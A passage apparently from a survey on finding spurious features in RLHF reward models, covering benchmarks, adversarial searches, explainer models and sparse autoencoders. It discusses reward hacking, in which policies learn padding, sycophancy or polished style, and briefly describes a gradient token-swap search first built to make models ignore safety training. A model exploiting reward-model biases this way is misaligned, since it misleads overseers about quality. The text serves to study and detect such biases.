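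Scores differed a good deal between models, including two from the same developer. One gave its highest scores to words such as "love" and "wonder" and its lowest to slurs and words for violence. The other scored "freedom" highest and gave most of its lowest scores to code fragments, but its second-lowest score in the entire vocabulary went to "homosexuals".

A low score alone doesn't prove a bias, because most nouns are poor answers to this question. Christian and colleagues therefore compared the models' rankings with those from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose between pairs of things, people and concepts. Among more than 7,000 items, visitors ranked "Black people" at about 203, whereas the models' average rank was 6,591. The visitors aren't a representative sample, and the site shows them pictures that the reward models don't receive, but neither difference seems likely to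 explain such a large gap. The researchers suggest that training data contain names of minority groups mainly in rejected, harmful responses. If so, these words lower reward much as length raises it, through correlation with something that matters. They couldn't test this because the models' training data are poorly documented.

They also report that reward models favour common words. Positive words tend to be common, so they controlled for sentiment. The effect was then significant in only 2 of 10 models when the prompt asked for the "best" thing, 5 when it asked for the "greatest", and 8 when it asked for the "worst". This is weak evidence of a general bias, because the result differs so much between "best" and "greatest", which mean nearly the same thing.

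Exhaustive scoring can't miss an answer within its range, and it needs no rewriter. But it covers only one-token answers, so it can't detect length bias. Longer answers quickly become too numerous to score exhaustively, since a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows about 66 billion two-token answers.

Someone still has to interpret the complete ranking. Christian and colleagues used lists of words that experts had rated for sentiment to summarize thousands of scores as a statement about positive and negative words. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used word lists from psychology to compare ten reward models and found that they differ along several dimensions of human value. They trace these differences to the pretrained language models underlying the reward models, which fits Eisenstein and colleagues' earlier finding that reward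 models from the same pretraining run share errors. In both studies of single words, the researchers named only patterns for which somebody had already compiled a list.

### Why a list of failures is not a named feature

To search for longer answers, Christian and colleagues used a method that other researchers had developed to find text that makes language models ignore their safety training. It starts from an arbitrary string and repeatedly swaps tokens, using the reward model's gradients to predict which swaps will raise the score. One string it found for "What is the best thing ever?" was ungrammatical and included "authentic Love" and "Cheers friend!" One reward model gave this string a score of 9.68, compared with 4.56 for that model's highest-scoring single token on a similar prompt. The method never adds or removes tokens, so it can't discover length bias either.

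Adversarial searches of this kind look for individual responses that score far higher than they should. Some alter tokens, while others have a language model write the candidates. Every success shows that the reward model makes mistakes, but a person who reads the string above can't tell whether the high score came from the mention of love, the asterisks around it, the friendly ending or the combination.

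Finding more bad answers with high rewards doesn't necessarily reveal which feature the reward model favours. Suppose a search returns 50 such answers. All 50 have headings, 45 cite a study and 30 end with a compliment. The headings may not explain the high rewards, because the language model that wrote the answers may put headings in everything, including answers with low rewards. The compliments might account for most of the excess reward even though 20 of the answers lack one. To identify the feature, a researcher has to compare these answers with low-scoring ones from the same language model, suggest a candidate, and test it by rewriting answers to add or remove it. The candidate also has to predict the reward model's behaviour on new prompts. Otherwise, the developer can correct the 50 known errors but has no way to recognise others.

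### Training a model to name the difference

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to do part of this work. The explainer receives a prompt and two responses, one of which scored higher, and describes behaviours that might account for the gap. It first learned from explanations written by GPT-4o. It then generated its own, which counted as successful if adding the described behaviour to the lower-scoring response raised its reward and removing it from the higher-scoring response lowered its reward. Direct preference optimisation then taught the explainer to favour successful explanations.

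Testing both directions partly protects against a rewriter that tidies every response it rewrites, because tidying makes the first test easier to pass but the second harder. Like RATE's double rewrite, testing both directions doesn't help when another change always accompanies the feature.

Individual edits can also go wrong. For the question "Why are waves always on land?", the explainer proposed that the reward model favours answers that ask which type of wave the user means. Adding such a question raised the reward by 2.47 points, but the rewriter had also deleted an irrelevant question about the moon. Removing the behaviour from the better answer lowered the reward by only 0.31 points, yet both results count as successes.

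After training, 38 to 48% of explanations passed both tests, depending on the explainer and the reward model. The rate was 35 to 38% for GPT-4o and 19 to 23% for an older method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes. If edits moved the reward up or down at random, about 25% of explanations would pass both tests. Training helps, but more than half of the explanations still fail at least one test.

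He and colleagues applied the explainer to 50 response pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B. After filtering and grouping the explanations, they had six candidate biases: padding, polished language, repeating the user's context, covering more than the user asked for, assertive wording, and precise statements of uncertainty. Padding is another name for length bias, so the method found the test case without anyone specifying it.

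The discovery is less independent than it appears. To cover more kinds of reward hacking, He and colleagues added training pairs from the work by Bharadwaj and colleagues on length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. The explainer had therefore seen examples of padding and expert-sounding language. Precise statements of uncertainty aren't on that list, so they are a better candidate for a new finding. By contrast, the hesitant phrase that Fein and colleagues tested lowered rewards, though in different reward models. A range such as "80–90% confidence" may sound more expert than "I'm not entirely sure". It may also be useful information, in which case rewarding it isn't a mistake.

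He and colleagues then retrained three reward models on pairs in which the worse response displayed one of the suspected biases. If those biases influence the scores, this should help more than the same amount of ordinary preference data. On a benchmark of responses designed to exploit reward models, RM-Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 70.2% to 78.7% with these targeted pairs and to 76.2% with ordinary data. FsfairX, the older model in the tests by Reber and colleagues, improved from 70.2% to 77.8% with the targeted pairs and to 74.8% with ordinary data. The advantage of 2.5 to 3 points suggests that the suspected biases do influence these two models' scores. A newer Skywork model reached almost the same accuracy with both kinds of data, 78.0% with the targeted pairs and 77.6% with ordinary data.

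## What reward-model benchmarks can reveal

A rewriting test or an automated search examines one reward model at a time. To compare dozens of them, developers use a benchmark, a fixed set of items that each contain a prompt, a response already judged better, and one or more worse responses. The reward model scores every response, and its accuracy is the share of items in which the better response gets the highest score.

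### How a bias turns into a wrong answer

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) includes an example about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment that illustrates quantum superposition. The example's scores come from the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B.

| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| One correct sentence | 4.48 |
| The same sentence with "entanglement" instead of "superposition" (wrong) | 4.47 |
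| The wrong sentence plus a clause on the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics | 4.66 |

An item that pairs the first two answers would count as correct by a margin of 0.01, but one that pairs the first with the third would count as wrong, because the better answer is short and plain while the worse one is longer and more polished. The extra clause adds 0.19 points to the score, far more than naming the right concept does.

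The accuracy score depends only on which answer wins, so a bias lowers accuracy only when it changes the winner. For example, a reward model might give the longer answer 0.94 extra points, as in the invented dataset of 1,000 pairs. If the better answer is shorter and would lead by 2 points at equal length, it still wins by 1.06, and accuracy is unaffected. If it would lead by 0.5, it loses by 0.44, and the benchmark counts an error. To expose a bias, a benchmark needs items in which the worse response has the feature and the two responses would otherwise score close together.

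### RewardBench

The first public benchmark for reward models came from Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*. It has 2,985 items in four categories.

| Category | Items | Better response | Worse response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | Usually from a stronger language model | Usually from a weaker one |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Follows the instruction | Often polished, but misses the instruction |
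| Safety | 740 | Refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless one | Does the opposite |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct code or mathematics | Code with a bug or a wrong solution |

Each item is a pair of responses, so random guessing scores 50%. The best model in the paper, ArmoRM, scored 89.0 overall, a figure that also includes older preference test sets at half weight.

Parts of this design control for style well. In many of the code items, the two responses differ by only one or two tokens, so neither length nor formatting can explain the model's choice. The Safety category includes both dangerous requests that a model should refuse and harmless requests that contain alarming words. UltraRM-13b preferred the refusal for only 18% of the dangerous requests but preferred the answer for 95% of the harmless ones. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat preferred the refusal for 93% of the dangerous requests and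 the answer for 42% of the harmless ones. One model leans towards answering and the other towards refusing, so a benchmark with only one kind of request would have given one of them a high score.

The Chat category has no such control. In 100 of its items, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the better answer and Alpaca, a much smaller model, wrote the worse one. Liu and colleagues point out, in arguing for RM-Bench, that a reward model could do well on such pairs by recognising the style of a powerful language model. Starling-RM-34B scored 96.9% on Chat but only 31.3% on the Chat Hard items whose worse response answers a closely related question instead. Difficulty alone would push accuracy towards 50%, so something about the wrong answers must have raised their scores, but the benchmark doesn't show what.

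### RM-Bench

RM-Bench removes most of the difference between sources by using GPT-4o to write both the correct and the incorrect answers, although an uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful responses. GPT-4o also produced three versions of each answer: concise, detailed, and detailed with markdown formatting. Pairing each correct version with each incorrect one gives nine comparisons for each of the 1,327 prompts.

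| | Worse answer concise | Worse answer detailed | Worse answer in markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Better answer concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Better answer detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Better answer in markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

A reward model that ignored style would do equally well on all three kinds of comparison. These are some of the original scores from 2024, which are now of historical interest:

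| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% | 64.9% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |

The last two models have almost the same average but opposite biases. BTRM does best when the better answer is more elaborate, and SOLAR does best when the better answer is plainer. The gap between Easy and Hard measures the direction and strength of the bias, which can't be recovered from the average.

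The comparison involves more than style, because the concise chat answers average 40 tokens and the detailed correct ones 351. GPT-4o made the concise answers by summarising, which can remove useful content. A model that prefers a detailed answer with one error to a bare correct sentence may therefore be responding to more than length, even if the benchmark counts that preference as wrong. Even the Normal comparisons differ in length, since the detailed wrong answers in Chat are about 16% longer than the detailed correct ones.

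### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the successor to RewardBench, has four responses per prompt, only one of them correct in most subsets. It contains 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unpublished questions from real users. The subsets cover factual errors (Factuality), exact instructions such as avoiding the letter u (Precise IF), mathematics (Math), refusals (Safety), staying on topic (Focus), and questions with several right answers (Ties).

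With one correct answer and three wrong ones, guessing scores 25%, and models score about 20 points lower than on the original benchmark. Part of the drop follows from the format. If a reward model ranks the correct answer above any single wrong answer 90% of the time, and the three comparisons are independent, it ranks the correct answer above all three only 73% of the time. The format also gives a spurious feature more chances to cause errors. If 2% of wrong answers have the feature, it appears in 2% of pairs but in almost 6% of sets with three wrong answers.

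Ties is the most useful subset for finding spurious features that haven't been named. A typical prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow. The score depends partly on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the best-scored and worst-scored right answers. If "red" and "green" are equally good answers, any difference in their rewards is spurious, and a researcher can measure it without knowing the cause. However, Ties has only 102 prompts, and a large difference doesn't show which feature caused it.

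Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average score in the original paper, 84.1. Its subset scores ranged from 66.3 on Precise IF to 98.4 on Focus. A low subset score could mean that the model favours some irrelevant feature or that it can't check whether a response follows the instruction. A high score may partly come from surface cues that correlate with the labels, such as the greater length of wrong answers in Focus.

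A benchmark score can depend heavily on information about what the benchmark's designers wanted. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek-V4-Flash as an LLM judge on every subset except Ties, and it averaged 68.3%. They then gave it written guidance that a language model had developed from 100 labelled examples per subset. With no change to its weights, the judge averaged 86.8% on the remaining items, slightly above the 84.7% that the Skywork model averages on those five subsets in the original table. Its Safety score rose from 68.0% to 96.4%, probably because the examples showed when the benchmark's designers expect a refusal. Such an improvement is useful, but it is weak evidence that the judge has become less biased.

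### Benchmarks for particular biases

Researchers can make a more targeted benchmark by altering an existing one. reWordBench (2025) transforms the inputs in ways that preserve their meaning, so the correct ranking should stay the same and nobody has to label the items again. Malik and colleagues list it as a test of typos and cite it for the "surprising brittleness" of reward models. If accuracy fell from 90% to 80% after such a change, at least 10% of the rankings would have reversed. The share could be as high as 20% if, for example, 15% went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right.

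JudgeBiasBench is designed to separate bias from ordinary mistakes. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, list 12 biases, including length, fake authority, assertiveness, emotional tone, and cues about gender or race. For each bias, they sampled 500 pairs of answers that people had already judged, then altered them to introduce the bias. In one illustration, the correct answer is "0.9 is greater than 0.11" and the wrong one begins with "Undoubtedly". Their measure counts only the pairs that the judge ranked correctly before the change, so a judge that already got the decimal comparison wrong isn't counted as biased towards assertiveness on that pair.

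Counting only the correct decisions that an edit turns into errors can make an unbiased judge appear biased. A neutral edit that moves rewards up or down at random will turn some close correct decisions into errors and some close errors into correct decisions, but the measure leaves out the errors that were corrected. Making a neutral edit to the same pairs would show how many reversals to expect if the judge had no bias.

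The researchers also use a strong language model to check the altered pairs, and they discard any pair on which its preference reverses. If that model has the bias being studied, this step will tend to remove the pairs that show the bias most clearly.

RewardHackBench focuses on faults that a careful reader would object to. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) built it in *HARVE* from 1,203 pairs of answers covering 13 kinds of fault. For 784 of the pairs, two New York attorneys drafted or revised questions and good answers about law, policy and compliance. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each answer to introduce one fault, such as unsupported authority, a missing step in the reasoning or the removal of a necessary caveat. Law students reviewed the results. The faulty versions are on average only 1% longer than the originals, so length can explain very little of a reward model's preference between them.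 The other 419 pairs are adapted from Chat Hard.

These are the scores that the researchers published in June 2026, before they modified any of the models:

| Reward model | RewardHackBench average | Lowest of the 13 faults | Removed caveats | RM-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 0.6B | 67.5% | 33.9% | 71.4% | 56.9% |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 70.0% | 45.7% | 74.3% | 59.6% |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 3B | 74.2% | 21.4% | 21.4% | 53.0% |
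| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2 3B | 82.8% | 65.7% | 75.7% | 69.4% |
| RM-Mistral 7B | 71.0% | 43.5% | 57.1% | 44.4% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1 8B | 84.1% | 60.9% | 62.9% | 54.7% |
| FsfairX 8B | 71.8% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 50.5% |
| InternLM2 20B | 79.9% | 61.4% | 77.1% | 62.7% |

The two benchmarks rank the models differently. Skywork-Llama-3.1 8B does best on RewardHackBench but comes fifth on RM-Bench Hard.

That model's Hard score also rose from 46.6% in the 2024 table to 54.7% in 2026, although the model is the same. Most of the difference seems to come from the averaging. The 2026 figure weights every prompt equally, and a third of the prompts concern safety, where the model does very well. Weighting the four domains equally would give about 49%. Both averages obscure the model's results in chat, code and mathematics, where it chooses the wrong answer about two times in three.

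*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, adds a test based on real votes. It uses Chatbot Arena pairs in which style and the person's choice conflict. In September 2026, five reward models agreed with the voters on 20% to 51% of these pairs, compared with 45% to 60% on RM-Bench Hard. Some of the disagreement may come from how the pairs were selected. If people usually prefer the more elaborate answer, selecting the exceptions also selects a disproportionate number of careless votes, which no reward model could predict.

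A high score on the original RewardBench does not guarantee that a reward model resists misleading style. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scores 93.8% on RewardBench but 67.3% on RM-Bench. The paper's own model, which writes out criteria and judges each one before choosing, scores 87.2% on RewardBench and 75.7% on RM-Bench. Someone choosing between the two by RewardBench score would pick the Skywork model, which copes less well with misleading style.

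### How a high average hides a narrow bias

Suppose a reward model would rank 900 of a benchmark's 1,000 items correctly if a certain feature didn't affect its scores. The feature matters in 20 items (2%), where only the worse response has it. The model would otherwise rank all 20 correctly, but the feature reverses 16 of those rankings (80%). Accuracy therefore falls by 1.6 points, from 90.0% to 88.4%.

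A drop of this size is easy to miss. With 1,000 items, the margin of sampling error is about 1.9 points either way. In the original RewardBench 2 table, first place leads second by 2.0 points, so a model could have this bias and still rank first. Its accuracy on the 20 affected items is only 20%, which would be obvious if they were grouped together, but grouping them requires knowing the feature.

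RewardHackBench shows how informative such grouping can be. GRM-Llama-3.2 3B averages 74.2%, but it scores the original above the version without caveats in only 15 of 70 pairs. These pairs make up 7% of the benchmark, and without them the model's average would be 78.3%. If they made up only 2%, they would lower the average by about one point. GPT-5-mini also wrote the versions with faulty reasoning, and GRM ranked every pair in one group of those correctly, so GPT-5-mini's polish can't fully explain the errors. The result fits Fein and colleagues' finding that expressions of uncertainty lower the reward, though in legal advice a missing caveat is a real defect.

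The RewardBench 2 leader is a more extreme case, because it rewards triple spaces between words in answers about politics. None of the ordinary responses that Wang and colleagues sampled seemed to contain triple spaces. If the responses in RewardBench 2 don't either, the model could score 100% and still prefer badly spaced text. A larger benchmark of the same kind wouldn't expose the bias, because the share of affected items would still be close to zero.

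### Whether scores predict results after training

When RewardBench came out, Lambert and colleagues called testing the link between its scores and success in training a crucial next step. The first results were discouraging. *RM-Bench* reports a correlation of only 0.21 between RewardBench scores and the performance of trained policies, compared with 0.55 for its own benchmark. These figures come from four reward models. Their p-values (0.51 and 0.07) match a calculation with 12 data points, presumably one for each model in mathematics, code and safety. With so few points, the difference between the two correlations could easily be due to chance. *RM-Bench* also used Hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but Normal accuracy for code, and another choice might have given a different result.

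*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after training, possibly because developers had started to tune their models to the benchmark. Malik and colleagues suspect something similar, because scores on the two versions of RewardBench agreed less closely for other developers' models than for their own.

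RewardBench 2 found that how well its scores predict a reward model's performance depends on how developers use the model. For best-of-N, 113 reward models each chose among 16 responses to questions from seven other benchmarks. The average quality of the chosen responses correlated at 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score. The sample includes both weak and strong models, which tends to raise a correlation, so the figure doesn't show how well the benchmark separates the top few.

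Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train policies with reinforcement learning. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on a set of standard tasks. Reward models with low scores on RewardBench 2 produced weaker policies, but those that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 all produced policies that averaged around 60. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different base models or were trained on different kinds of prompts. In those cases, some of the highest-scoring reward models gave little or no improvement. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

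The contrast makes sense because best-of-16 only chooses among ordinary responses, while reinforcement learning can move the policy towards responses unlike any in the benchmark.

Even the correlation of 0.87 doesn't show that a reward-model benchmark can predict which spurious features a policy will pick up. Most of the seven benchmarks in that test measure whether answers are correct or follow instructions. A policy could become more flattering, or add a pointless phrase to every answer, without scoring lower on school mathematics. Its scores would then match the reward-model benchmark's prediction while the bias grew.

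There is some direct evidence that reducing a known bias on a benchmark also changes behaviour. *BiasReducer* (Liu et al.) edited the final layer of RM-Mistral 7B to weaken its response to features such as length and sycophancy, which raised its RM-Bench Hard score from 44.6% to 55.4%. Using the edited rewards for best-of-N and reinforcement learning reduced padding and sycophancy, as judged by Claude Sonnet 5, while judged quality stayed about the same. This is better evidence than a correlation across different reward models because it compares two versions of one model. But it covers only one reward model and features the researchers chose in advance.

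### Regressions and unlisted features

Running a benchmark takes far less work than training a policy for each candidate reward model. RewardBench requires scores for 5,970 responses and RM-Bench for 7,962. Because the items stay the same, developers can also compare two versions of a model and see whether fixing one problem has caused another. In *HARVE*, Liu and colleagues edited GRM-Llama-3.2 3B to correct its worst faults on RewardHackBench, and accuracy on those faults rose from 46.5% to 82.9%. The model's average score on RM-Bench Hard also rose, from 53.0% to 56.6%, but its mathematics score fell from 36.2% to 28.9%. Without a second benchmark and separate scores for each domain, the researchers might have missed that drop.

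This kind of check works even if nobody knows why the mathematics score fell. A benchmark can reveal that a reward model has become worse without testing for the responsible feature, if that feature affects enough of the benchmark's items.

Benchmarks have a much harder time catching a feature that nobody thought to include. RM-Bench varies length and markdown, JudgeBiasBench covers 12 biases, and RewardHackBench covers 13 faults. He and colleagues built RewardExplainer partly because lists of predefined attributes miss other preferences, but they used RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench to test whether correcting the biases it found had improved their reward models. Removing a bias absent from both lists would have raised neither score, unless it overlapped with something on one of them.

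## Feature attribution and the reward model's internal features

A benchmark compares only a reward model's final scores. Feature attribution methods divide a score among the words of a response or among features inside the model. They don't require a list of biases in advance, so they could in principle point to a spurious feature that no benchmark covers.

### Dividing a score among words

The simplest method deletes one word at a time and records how far the reward falls. For example, an imaginary reward model gives 2 points for naming the right city, 0.5 for opening with a compliment and 0.02 for every word. If a user asks for the capital of Australia, the response "Great question! The capital is Canberra." earns 2.62 points.

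| Deleted word | Fall in reward |
|---|---|
| Great | 0.52 |
| question | 0.52 |
| The | 0.02 |
| capital | 0.02 |
| is | 0.02 |
| Canberra | 2.02 |

These scores expose the compliment. They add up to 3.12, more than the reward itself, because deleting either word of the compliment forfeits the full 0.5 points. (Shapley values, which Verhoeven and colleagues used to divide predictions among annotated features, avoid this double counting.)

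Length barely shows up in the scores of individual words. In a 200-word response, length would add 4 points, twice as much as the right city, but deleting any one word would remove only 0.02 of those points. On a heat map that colours each word by its score, "Canberra" and the compliment would stand out from 197 nearly blank words. Adding up the scores of those 197 words would reveal the bias, but only a researcher who already suspected length would have a reason to do it.

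Deletion also leaves broken sentences. A real reward model might score "The capital Canberra" lower than "The capital is Canberra" for being ungrammatical, and the method would attribute the whole drop in score to the word "is".

Gradient-based methods avoid deleting anything. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the gradient measures how fast the reward would change if those numbers changed slightly. In *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), researchers at ETH Zürich use the size of the gradient as a token's importance:

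importance(t) = ‖ ∂R / ∂embedding(t) ‖

Measuring the size of the reward's gradient at each token is much faster than scoring the response again for every deleted word, but it doesn't show whether a token raises or lowers the reward. It is also even less suited to detecting length bias, because a gradient describes the effect of changing a token slightly, not of removing it. If a reward depended only on the number of tokens, every gradient would be zero.

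### When the user doesn't know what to look for

Heat maps have exposed shortcuts in image classifiers, including one that recognised wolves by the snow behind them. But a shortcut is easier to see in a heat map after someone has pointed it out. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether explanations help people who haven't been told about the shortcut.

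They trained classifiers to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, detect arthritis in knee X-rays, and recognise dog breeds. In the training images for one class, they planted a small text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. For example, every hand X-ray of a child before puberty might carry a hospital's tag. To check whether a classifier relied on the artifact, they added it to images that the classifier had assigned to other classes. They called the classifier spurious if it then assigned more than 85% of those images to the class with the planted artifact, and normal if it reassigned fewer than 10% whichever artifact they added.

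The researchers tested three kinds of explanation. Heat maps, made with four gradient-based methods, show which parts of an image mattered to a prediction. Concept scores measure how much a prediction depends on a concept the user supplies, such as a clinical sign. Influence rankings list the training images that most affected a prediction.

All three methods worked better when the user knew about the artifact. Heat maps of tagged images usually highlighted the tag, and concept scores detected the tag and the stripes if the user had listed them as concepts. Influence rankings returned more tagged training images, but only if the user started from a tagged image. Heat maps and concept scores detected the blur poorly even when the researchers knew it was there.

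When the tag wasn't on the list of concepts, the distribution of scores for the other concepts did not differ significantly between a classifier that relied on the tag and one that didn't.

Heat maps also produced false positives. The table shows how similar the heat map of a tagged image was to an ideal one that marks only the tag. A score of 1 means they are identical.

| Heat-map method | Bone age, relies on tag | Bone age, ignores tag | Dog breeds, relies on tag | Dog breeds, ignores tag |
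|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

For dog breeds, the heat maps highlighted the tag almost as strongly when the classifier ignored it as when the classifier used it, and the plain gradient highlighted it slightly more when the classifier ignored it. Seeing the tag highlighted would therefore have given an auditor very little evidence about whether the classifier used it.

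The evidence about untagged images is less clear. Adebayo and colleagues compared heat maps from spurious and normal classifiers on ordinary images, and concluded that nothing in them would alert a user to the tag. But the bone-age heat maps did differ. For three of the four methods, their similarity was only 0.35 to 0.39, which the researchers classify as weak by their own rule of thumb. It is hard to say whether the tag caused the difference without knowing how much the maps of two normal classifiers differ.

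A study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, is easier to interpret. They rated how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Among participants not warned about spurious signals, the median rating of the spurious classifier was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation. The explanations may have made people more hesitant, but not enough to reject the classifier. Those who saw influence rankings also gave the normal classifier a 3. Even after a warning, only the participants who saw concept scores rated the spurious classifier below the midpoint, at 2.

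### Information that people can't see

People may overlook evidence of a shortcut in an explanation. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replaced the human reader with a separate classifier. For each planted artifact, they trained 100 image classifiers that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They then trained the separate classifier to identify a model's group from its explanations, using 70 models from each group, and tested it on the remaining 30 from each. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

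The artifacts were a small square, a stripe and random noise, in two datasets of simple computer-drawn shapes. The second classifier, using heat maps, was right 72 to 83% of the time on one dataset and 99 to 100% on the other. It scored 68 to 89% using influence rankings and 57 to 74% using concept scores.

On the second dataset, heat maps revealed the shortcut at least 98% of the time even for images that lacked the artifact and belonged to an unaffected class. This is surprising because nothing in such an image triggers the shortcut. In a simpler test on the other dataset, the researchers drew idealised heat maps marking exactly what each model should be using, and for images of this kind those maps were no better than guessing at revealing the shortcut. The real heat maps must therefore differ in some other way, perhaps as a side effect of training on altered images.

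The result doesn't contradict the study with human participants, because the second classifier was trained on many examples of models known to have the same artifact, and the participants didn't have those examples. To find length bias this way, a developer would have to train dozens of reward models with the bias and dozens without it. Cardozo and colleagues show that the explanations contain information about the shortcut, but a developer can't use their method to extract it without already knowing which shortcut to plant.

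Both papers studied image classifiers. Adebayo and colleagues cite similar work on text by Bastings and colleagues (2021), who found that how well attribution works depends on the task, the shortcut and the dataset. Later work on language reward models has mostly used the models' internal features. This could solve the problem with length, because a reward model may represent length in one place even though it is spread over all the words in a response.

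### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

At each layer, a language model represents a token as a hidden state, a list of thousands of numbers. One number rarely corresponds to one recognisable property, because the model stores many properties as overlapping patterns across the list. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these patterns. In the version that Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, used, it does so in two steps:

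z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

x is the hidden state and b is a learned offset. The matrix W_enc turns x into a score for each feature in a large dictionary. TopK keeps the K highest scores and sets the others to zero. Each column of W_dec holds one feature's pattern, and the second step adds up the patterns of the active features to reconstruct the hidden state as x̂. Training adjusts the matrices and the offset to reduce the squared error ‖x − x̂‖².

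For example, suppose each hidden state has only two numbers and the dictionary has three patterns, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with K = 1 and no offset. For the hidden state (3, 4), the scores are 3, 4 and 5. The autoencoder keeps only the highest score and reconstructs the state as 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), with no error. For (4, 4), the highest score is 5.6, the reconstruction is (3.36, 4.48), and the squared error is 0.64. If many hidden states looked like (4, 4), training would shift one of the patterns towards that direction.

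Training the autoencoder requires no labels or list of features. Because only a limited number of features can be active at once, it has to describe each state with a few patterns that are useful for many texts, and people can often recognise these patterns. But it is trained to reconstruct the states accurately, so, like the autoencoders used on preference data, it can miss a rare pattern that has a large effect on the reward.

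### A reward made of features

Zhang and colleagues built a reward model, SARM, in which every point of reward comes from a feature. They trained an autoencoder on hidden states from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model. They then removed the later layers and computed the reward as a weighted sum of the features at the response's final token:

r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_M z_M

The version built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model has a dictionary of 65,536 features, at most 192 of which are active at a time. The researchers kept the autoencoder's encoder fixed and trained the weights and the layers below the encoder on ordinary preference pairs.

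This gives an exact breakdown of any gap between two rewards. If a feature that responds to long answers had a weight of 0.3 and activations of 4 for one response and 1 for another, it would contribute 0.9 points to the gap. Length would then be a single entry in the breakdown instead of a small effect spread across every word. An autoencoder might not learn a single feature for length, but Fein and colleagues found that removing one direction from a reward model's final state largely removed its response to length, so a compact representation is plausible.

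The design seems to lose little accuracy. SARM's largest version, which has 4.3 billion parameters after its later layers are removed, scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model. However, the breakdown explains only SARM. A developer can't audit an existing reward model by training a second one with this design, because the second may have different biases.

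Zhang and colleagues also multiplied the weight of a safety-related feature by a constant. Rewards rose for good answers to unsafe requests and hardly changed for other responses. In a weighted sum, changing a weight only affects responses in which that feature is active, so the test confirms that the feature is active mainly in those good answers. It doesn't show which property of the answers activates the feature, because a feature that detected a stock phrase found in most refusals would produce the same result.

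### Ranking features without a list

Researchers have searched reward models' features for causes of reward since at least 2024, when Logan Riggs and Jannik Brinkmann trained sparse autoencoders on a reward model. They found features that had a large effect on the reward but didn't account for all of the differences in reward between responses.

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, ranked the features of small reward models that they had trained on about 102,000 pairs of safer and less safe responses. Their autoencoder has 16,384 features. For each feature, they added up its activation over all the chosen responses (h⁺) and all the rejected ones (h⁻), then calculated

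s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

where C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all the features. A score far from zero means that the feature separates chosen from rejected responses.

The constant C keeps features with tiny totals from topping the ranking by chance, but it also lowers the scores of rare features that may matter. With C = 200, a feature with totals of 300 and 100 scores 0.33, while one with totals of 3 and 0 scores only 0.015, even though it appears only in chosen responses. The ranking uses the labels in the data, not the reward, so a feature could rank high with no effect on the reward, or low with a large one.

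GPT-4o then rated the highest-ranked features for relevance to safety, and Shi and colleagues kept the 32 with the top rating. They describe this step as a way to filter out spurious patterns that separate chosen from rejected responses but have nothing to do with safety. The method finds features without a list of candidates, but the researchers chose the topic in advance and discarded features that didn't fit it. Someone searching for hidden biases would want the spurious patterns, and would use the same procedure but keep the features with the lowest relevance ratings.

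A test on the training data suggests that the 32 features capture something about safety. The researchers used them to choose 5% of the preference pairs, swapped the labels on those pairs, and trained a new reward model. The table shows the accuracy of the 1-billion-parameter version on two parts of the original RewardBench.

| Pairs with swapped labels | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 89.4% |
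| Random 5% | 92.8% | 84.1% |
| 5% chosen by reward gap | 77.7% | 57.5% |
| 5% chosen by safety features | 71.8% | 91.3% |

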